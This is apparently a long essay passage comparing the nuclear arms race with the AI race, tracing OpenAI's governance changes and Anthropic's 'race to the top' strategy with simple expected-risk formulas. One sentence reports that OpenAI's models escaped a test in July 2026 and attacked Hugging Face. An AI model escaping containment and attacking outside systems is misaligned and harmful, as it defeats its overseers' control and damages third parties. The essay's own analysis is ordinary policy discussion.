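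A few Allied scientists had already decided for themselves that a monopoly was too dangerous. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working on the project in Canada, passed secrets to the Soviet Union and called this a contribution to the safety of mankind. By some estimates, spies like him saved the Soviet programme about two years. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since a few people overruled everyone who thought the secret should be kept.

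The United States tried to give up its monopoly by agreement. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, because inspections alone might miss violations. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

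The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first. Each side was asking the other to trust it during a transition when only one of them had bombs. Franck and colleagues had warned that a lack of trust would be the main obstacle, and the United States did not help build trust when it tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which never took effect.

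### Russell's case for threatening war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should use its atomic monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. His plan follows from a problem that also appears in Polborn's model: a careful winner makes the world safer only if it can restrain the others.

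Russell expected a nuclear arms race to end in a war that might destroy civilisation, and thought that only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent such a war. He argued that while only one side had atomic bombs, it could win a fairly short war, and that the Soviet leaders would probably give way because they knew this. He also drew on his recent experience with Hitler. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* recounts that he had supported appeasement on pacifist grounds and had come to think he was wrong.

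*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) lists the conditions for war that Russell set in an October 1945 article: persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without exhausting the victor, the world government must be democratic, and the purpose must be to make later wars less likely.

A simple calculation shows why the argument was stronger than it may now seem. Let r be the chance that the Soviet Union would refuse and have to be fought, and a the harm of that early war. Let h be the chance of a nuclear war later if nobody made the threat, and b the harm of that war. If the threat or the early war would rule out the later one, the threat reduces the expected harm when

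ra < hb.

If the later war would be ten times as bad and there was an even chance of refusal, the threat would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a later war was above 5%. No such war has happened, but that does not show that the chance was below 5% in 1947.

The formula's weakness lies in its other terms. The United States had about 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and 50 a year later, while the Soviet army was large and close to western Europe, so an early war might not have been short or limited. If an early war would have been half as bad as a later one, the chance of a later war would have to exceed 25%. A threat could also make refusal more likely. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed patiently containing Soviet power, warned that public threats could leave a government unable to yield even when it wanted to. The formula also doesn't show who would have controlled the victors.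 The American government rejected preventive war in a 1950 strategy paper, partly because a surprise attack would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards.

Russell's confidence also faded. In a private letter of May 1948, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still endorsed the policy. That November he told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war after it had them, or submission. He clearly preferred the first. Perkins points out that Russell left out peaceful coexistence, which is roughly what happened.

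His later statements conflict. In 1951 he admitted he had hoped threats would make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he said Communists had invented the story that he had supported preventive war. In 1959 he told the BBC that the story was entirely true and that he did not repent, adding that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." In his autobiography he said he had forgotten, which Perkins finds hard to believe.

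Scholars still disagree about whether Russell called for preventive war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that he did. Perkins thinks that a man who expects his threat to succeed is not advocating war in the same sense as one who expects it to fail. The distinction matters for judging Russell's character, but it would have mattered less to people in Moscow if his threat had failed and war had followed. Anyone who sincerely makes such a threat accepts the risk of war, and Russell accepted it on behalf of millions who had no say.

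### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the American government had to decide whether to race again. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and its explosive power has no natural limit. Nobody yet knew how to make one. Edward Teller, a physicist who had studied the idea since the war, pressed for an all-out effort.

The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met that October. All eight members present opposed the effort. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, because it would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that giving it up would set an example that might limit war. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also considered it evil, but they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought monitoring would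 probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and that the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. The six wanted something like a unilateral pause, while Fermi and Rabi wanted something closer to a conditional one.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb did not believe that Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. Teller, the military chiefs and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission argued that if only the Soviet Union had the bomb, it could intimidate the United States and its allies. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers for a few minutes, asked whether the Russians could build one and, when they said yes, decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first full-scale device, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a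 true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

The Federation of American Scientists blames Teller for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, arguing that Moscow built its own after hearing of his project. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government already understood what such a weapon could do, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet physicists had been working on the problem since before Truman's decision. The claim that the rival would build the weapon anyway was therefore much better supported in 1950 than in 1944, and American restraint would probably not have stopped Stalin.

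Still, the United States may not have needed to hurry to build the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of its second weapons laboratory, later argued that the country could safely have waited, because its atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up. Truman never offered the joint pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how Moscow would have replied.

Sakharov found, as the scientists in Chicago had, that the people who built the bomb would have little say in how it was used. When he gave a toast after the 1955 test, a Soviet marshal replied with a crude joke. Sakharov took the joke to mean that the use of the weapon "would lie entirely outside our control." He wrote that he had already known this but had never felt it so strongly.

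### How far the comparison with AI holds

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on keeping advanced AI under control before he resigned. In his 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s. He thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and hopes he would then have resigned, as Rotblat did, or signed Szilard's petition.

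He concludes that anyone who races should write down beforehand what would make them stop, such as a large lead or a change in the rival, and have a workable plan for stopping. They should also keep checking how close the rival is, so as not to "race your own shadow." Compton had no such information in 1942, and Groves set up his own intelligence group only in late 1943, when the factories were already being built. A written condition would have obliged the project's leaders to give a new reason for continuing, though it would not have forced the project to end. Saunders doesn't think an AI company could realistically send everyone home, so he suggests that it stop making its models more capable and work on making them reliable.

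He also asks whether the United States could have drawn away the scientists Germany needed without building a bomb itself. The Allies did sabotage Norwegian production of heavy water for German reactors. Such measures reduce the danger from a rival without creating a second danger.

In one respect, AI developers have a better case for racing than the Allies had in 1944. Their rivals are plainly still in the race, since anyone can compare the models they release. But AI developers differ far less from one another than the Allies did from Nazi Germany. Saunders believes some Western companies would be more responsible than others, but he is unsure by how much and expects the difference to change.

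The greatest difference is that a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so what mattered most was which government had it and what that government chose to do. In an AI race, as Grace warned, the winner may be the AI itself, however good the developer's values are.

Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that did not depend on who held the bomb. They could study the question with well-tested physics before the first test, and their calculations suggested that it would not happen. A reader of Saunders's essay objects that the calculations did not settle the question beyond reasonable doubt, since Fermi and others kept rechecking them until the day of the test. Saunders would have accepted the test only on overwhelming evidence, and thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world would probably have been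 too high. He doubts that anyone can make comparably precise calculations about AI.

Deterrence also works differently with AI. Rotblat wanted the Allies to have a bomb because the threat of retaliation might restrain Hitler, and owning one was enough for that. A careful developer with its own superintelligence might deter a hostile government in the same way, but the threat of retaliation would not make a careless rival's system safe once the rival had lost control of it.

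## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: whether a founding purpose holds

Unlike the atomic scientists, OpenAI's founders tried to keep a say over their technology by writing their purpose into the organisation that would build it. The break-even condition depends on the assumption that a developer with better values at the start will still have them when it wins. OpenAI's history is the longest well-documented test of that assumption.

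### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He gave no reason to think a new group would do better than Google. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public mainly through Musk's later lawsuit.

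Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk complaining that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. By then Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had launched OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company.

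In 2017 the founders argued over who should run OpenAI and whether it should become a business. That September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", parts of which *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they refused to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they replied that the negotiations had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him.

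They were almost as blunt with Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they told him they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Brockman and Sutskever held their own colleagues to the standard they applied to Google. They did not want the future to depend on anyone's good character, and thought the right legal structure could prevent this. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board.

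### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that its main duty was to humanity. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

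The promise follows naturally from the founders' stated aims. A developer that wants only a good outcome has no reason to mind which careful team produces it, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that don't mind who wins take every precaution. If careful developers believed such promises from one another, they would have no reason to race each other. They might still race careless developers, whom the promise does not cover.

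OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the promise, and the full Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But Altman (2026) left the promise out of the five principles he published that April in *Our principles*. The closest he came was to write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which a company can do without leaving the race. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed, but he did not explain what had happened to the promise.

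Even if OpenAI meant to keep the promise, it would rarely have to stop competing. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and careful, and people who started a laboratory because they distrusted the existing ones are unlikely to decide that a rival qualifies. OpenAI must also believe that the rival will reach AGI first, so it never has to stop while it is confident of its own lead. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is the obvious candidate for such a rival. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, which was within the two-year limit. OpenAI could have replied that it expected to get there sooner, or that Anthropic meant something less than AGI.

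It may already be too late to keep the promise. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, reports that Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said he thought AGI had arrived. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI did not show that Astra met the Charter's definition. If Brockman is right, nobody can now come close to AGI before OpenAI does, and the promise expired unused. Otherwise it still applies, but OpenAI has no agreed test for what would trigger it.

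The promise also conflicts with the fear that led to OpenAI's founding. If OpenAI stopped competing with a leading rival and helped it instead, that one project could end up far ahead of everyone else. The founders would have needed to trust that project's leaders more than they had trusted Hassabis, Musk or one another.

### The price of computing power

By 2017, OpenAI had realised that it would need billions of dollars for computing. In July of that year, Sutskever told Musk that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk, a major early donor, gave $38 million in all, so donations on that scale would have been far too small.

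Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control in 2019, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. Microsoft's returns were capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the cap and the Charter's promise as two ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

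Investors gained more influence as OpenAI needed more money. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company without profit caps. The nonprofit could still refuse, but OpenAI would then owe them billions.

OpenAI then proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would have given up control. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* describes a letter in which more than 30 people, including former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The founders had relied on the company's own structure to protect its purpose, but it took help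 from outside officials with the power to block the deal to keep the nonprofit in control.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed its profit cap and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The board decides how to weigh them, according to Mint. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that Microsoft owns 27% and other investors and employees own 47%, which leaves about 26% for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

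Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose that under the old system investors could have taken at most $1 trillion in total, and that the nonprofit would have received everything above that. A 26% owner receives 26% of everything. The old arrangement is better for the nonprofit if total profits V satisfy

V − 1 > 0.26V,

with V in trillions of dollars, which means profits above about $1.35 trillion. With total profits of $1 trillion, the foundation now gets $260 billion instead of nothing. With $10 trillion, it gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if their price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore some of the difference. The $1 trillion limit is invented, but any limit gives the same pattern. The restructuring favours the foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success,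 and costs it most if OpenAI builds what its founders had in mind.

### The board that could not dismiss its chief executive

The nonprofit's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but, as Fortune (2023) reported, gave no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within days Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

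The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and its duty was to humanity, not investors. But OpenAI depended on researchers who could resign and on computers that belonged to Microsoft. The New York Times reported that Helen Toner, a director, had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was a reasonable position under the Charter, but if OpenAI had collapsed, its staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

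The episode is weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. In 2024, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 email shows that the lack of trust was at least six years old by then. Whatever the directors' reasons, they found that they could not remove the chief executive against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor.

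### Safety promises under competition

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing people who knew the team, that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power.

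*OpenAI Report Card*, an audit that critics published a year after the restructuring, lists three more safety teams that OpenAI has closed: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. The closed teams' work may continue, since a company can move researchers into the groups that build its models. But researchers are better able to resist a product deadline when they have their own budget and a leader responsible only for safety.

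Critics have also focused on the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Until its filing for 2023, OpenAI told the US tax authorities that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the next filing reduced this to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of "safely" with the restructuring. However, the shorter wording nearly matches the Charter's description of the mission in 2018, when OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit. The removal of the clause about financial return is more revealing, because OpenAI by then needed to generate a return.

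OpenAI made a more important change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The framework, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards OpenAI must have before developing or releasing models with dangerous abilities. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

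This rule is sensible in that withholding a dangerous system may protect nobody if anyone can already use a similar one from another company. But in Polborn's model, such reasoning can lead each developer to relax its restrictions toward those of the least careful. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective should slow that process, although OpenAI judges whether it has kept the promise. Anthropic has since revised its safety policy too.

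In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival was about to win. In 2025 it reserved the right to relax its rules if a careless rival went ahead. The two positions are consistent because they concern different kinds of rival. But the 2018 promise applies only if OpenAI trusts a rival and expects to lose to it, while any careless company can trigger the 2025 rule.

### Musk v. OpenAI

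Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave his money. Nine jurors in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026 they took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and the judge accepted their verdict. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its purpose.

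Musk said he would appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, he had not formally appealed by October because he was waiting for the court to issue a separate final judgment on these claims. His competition claims and a court-ordered mediation were ongoing.

Musk was an awkward defender of the founding purpose. He had tried to take control of OpenAI himself, and by the time he sued he owned a competitor. But hardly anyone else could have brought the case. Humanity, to whom OpenAI says it owes its main duty, cannot sue, and attorneys general have many other things to do. Time limits on lawsuits are also a poor fit for a purpose that changes gradually, because each step may look too small to justify suing, and a donor who waits until the pattern is obvious may miss the deadline.

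### Evidence that the purpose has lasted

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its own work under its written safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. After testing its Astra model before release, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. The framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Altman called for standards across the field but added that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

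OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September, for 11 days. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises a November essay in which Altman and Brockman described a real competitive disadvantage and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

Liu (2026), in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports doubts about the August pause. Outsiders could not check whether the new safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI had paused for safety or because a training run had gone badly. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% from one quarter to the next, which disappointed investors comparing it with Anthropic. But disappointed investors also make a real pause more expensive, as does the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates will take about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

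The pauses came after serious failures. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then launched Astra less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. The company has shown that it will accept a delay of weeks for safety, which is much less than the Charter's offer to give up the race. Still, the Framework had an effect that the Charter never had, probably because it depends on tests of OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI did not have to trust a rival or admit that it was losing.

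The nonprofit also still has formal control of the company. Its independence is more doubtful, since *OpenAI Report Card* found that nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. The audit also cites a court filing showing that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. This does not prove wrongdoing, but OpenAI promised in its Charter to minimise such conflicts of interest.

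In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. They include minimising harm and protecting people's ability to direct their own lives, which is close to what the founders wanted in 2015. However, the Model Spec governs the models' conduct, not when the company should stop competing or who may overrule its leaders.

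### A new developer for every loss of trust

DeepMind's founders shared OpenAI's worry about control by one company, and tried to address it from inside Google. According to Time, when they sold DeepMind in 2014 they got Google to promise never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

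Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. OpenAI began with no owner and gave up some of its independence in return for money. Both laboratories needed more computing power than they could pay for themselves.

People who lost confidence in one developer have repeatedly started another. OpenAI was founded in response to DeepMind. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic after disagreements about safety and how far they could trust OpenAI's leaders. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* recounts how Musk founded xAI in 2023 after failing to take control of OpenAI. He registered the company in the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence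 in June 2024. He said it would build only a safe superintelligence, and that this focus would protect it from commercial pressure.

The newer companies have also had trouble keeping to their first plans. CNBC reported that xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024. Sutskever said in late 2025 that he could see good reasons to release AI gradually instead of waiting until superintelligence was finished.

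Each founder could make a reasonable case for starting a new company, but together they turned a field with one feared leader into a race among several. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding hostile teams usually raises the risk of disaster. But the founders had feared a dictatorship as well as an accident, and competition makes it harder for any one company to control AGI alone. Altman and Brockman make this point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Whether the foundings helped therefore depends on whether monopoly or haste is the greater danger.

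### How much a few companies can show

Suppose that DeepMind's lost bid for independence and OpenAI's restructuring both count as failures to keep a founding purpose. If every survival rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, n failures in n cases give an expected rate of

1/(n + 2),

or 25% for two cases. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 63%. It also depends on how one classifies the cases. OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control and its safety rules did slow it down in 2026, and anyone who counts this as success would expect a rate of 50%.

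The cases are also not independent, because the same few people founded several of these companies, and the companies raised money in the same markets for the same expensive computers. The sample is biased too. A laboratory that refused investors' terms would probably have fallen behind, and few people would now study it as a frontier developer. It might have kept its values because it never became successful enough for them to be tested.

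OpenAI's need for capital gave investors influence over its structure, its employees could defeat its board by threatening to leave, and competition gave it reasons to loosen its rules. These mechanisms are better evidence than the count because any developer that tries to win a race for AGI will face the same pressures, however sincere its founders are.

A developer deciding whether to enter should therefore multiply its expected advantage by the chance that the advantage will last. Let p be that chance, and suppose that a developer that loses its advantage becomes as dangerous as its rival but no worse. Entry then lowers the total risk only if

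D < pw(R − M).

In the original example, the limit on added danger falls from 4 points to 2 if p is 50%, and to 1 if p is 25%. If entering the race adds 3 points, the developer needs to be more than 75% sure it will still be the better developer when it wins.

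## Anthropic's strategy: leading in order to raise everyone's standards

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it with a dangerous technology, then started another company to build the same technology. A careful developer that wins the race makes the world safer only if it is still careful by then, as OpenAI's history shows. The founders' justification adds to the better-developer argument the idea that a careful developer might also do good without winning, by getting its rivals to adopt its precautions.

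### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Anthropic gave its original reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. The company expected to learn how mainly by experiment, and it thought the experiments needed the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them can produce convincing evidence of the danger.

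Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It also trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. If alignment was hard but solvable, the company would find safe methods and spread them. If it was unsolvable, the company's job would be to prove this and warn the world so that it could stop. Because signs that alignment was unsolvable might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should always act as though alignment might be unsolvable unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

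Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, objected in his notes on the essay that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to accelerate. He wrote that the company did not explain how it would resist those incentives, or why other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work.

Anthropic later wrote a constitution for Claude, a document describing the character and values it wants the model to have. In the wording that circulated in late 2025, the company calls its position a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. On the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika quoted the passage and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology for themselves, a danger the bet does nothing to reduce.

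The bet also depends on powerful AI coming whatever Anthropic does. This has become harder to judge as the company has grown, because it now helps set the speed of the field, which a small laboratory can treat as given. By May 2026, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), Anthropic was one of the most aggressive companies in building larger models.

### How the race to the top works

Amodei answered Matuschak's question about other laboratories in his November 2026 essay. When recruits choose a company because it has adopted some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can put similar pressure on rivals. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

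The evidence for this mechanism is mostly Amodei's experience of hiring. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, points out that candidates may praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. That mistake would usually have good effects, but the pressure would be weaker than it looks.

Since the benefit comes from imitation, Amodei can consistently deny that the strategy means rushing. An extra term in the break-even condition shows what imitation is worth. Let k be the amount by which a careful developer's example reduces the risk if a rival wins. Entry then lowers the total risk if

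D < w(R − M) + (1 − w)k.

With the original figures (R = 30%, M = 20%, w = 40%) and k = 5 points, the limit on added danger rises from 4 points to 7. A developer with no chance of winning would still do good as long as the added danger, D, was smaller than k.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Leading therefore increases w and k on one side of the condition and D on the other. Suppose a company in second place has w = 20% and k = 4 points, and taking the lead would raise these to 40% and 6 points. The limit would rise from 5.2 points to 7.6, so taking the lead would be worthwhile only if it added less than 2.4 points of danger. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Anthropic has not published estimates.

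The same commentary describes Anthropic as racing toward both superintelligence and better practices, and drawing its rivals into both races. Its author thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. If so, k is small even when rivals copy those practices faithfully, but the race to superintelligence still speeds up.

### What rivals copied

The clearest success is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to introducing stricter safeguards if a model became able to do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European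 Union.

Dubach objects that the similarity between the companies' frameworks does not prove that Anthropic influenced them, because the companies also faced the same pressure from regulators. Anthropic's case is stronger for OpenAI and DeepMind, which acted before the laws existed, though they may have expected regulation. It is weaker for companies that published frameworks later, but Anthropic can claim some credit for those too if its policy influenced the laws.

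A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee and checks whether it follows its own safety rules. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

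Rivals have been slower to copy precautions that lose customers. In an October 2026 post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei conceded that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them. He added that competitors sometimes advertise their own more permissive models. Some companies have introduced similar filters, but weaker filters attract more customers. Amodei also believed that Anthropic was still the only frontier developer to refuse sales to companies under Chinese control.

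The race to the top therefore seems to work best for practices that impress recruits and cost little in sales. That is a serious limit, because the precautions that matter most for superintelligence may be very expensive. For example, a developer might have to leave its best model unused for months while competitors sold theirs.

### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei's best example of a sacrifice by Anthropic is the delayed release of Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

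The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* gives a less flattering account, in which Anthropic planned to release Mythos once OpenAI had better models on the market. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic's safeguards had improved by June and holding back a model does less good once others sell something comparable. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude four years earlier, and in both cases its restraint ended at about the same time as its lead. That timing would fit a company that did not want to push the public frontier forward, but also one that was willing to give up its lead and nothing more.

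The delay probably did some good. Constantin (2026) notes in *I take responsibility* that by October Anthropic judged a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to be nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the partners had gained several months to prepare. But a company that holds back a release can keep using the model in its own research, so such a delay protects the public from misuse but doesn't necessarily slow the race.

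### The withdrawn promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise applied regardless of what anyone else did. Saunders recommended this kind of written stopping condition to anyone who races.

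In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, Anthropic withdrew the promise. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Polborn makes a similar modeling assumption, that the least restrained system sets the risk for everyone.

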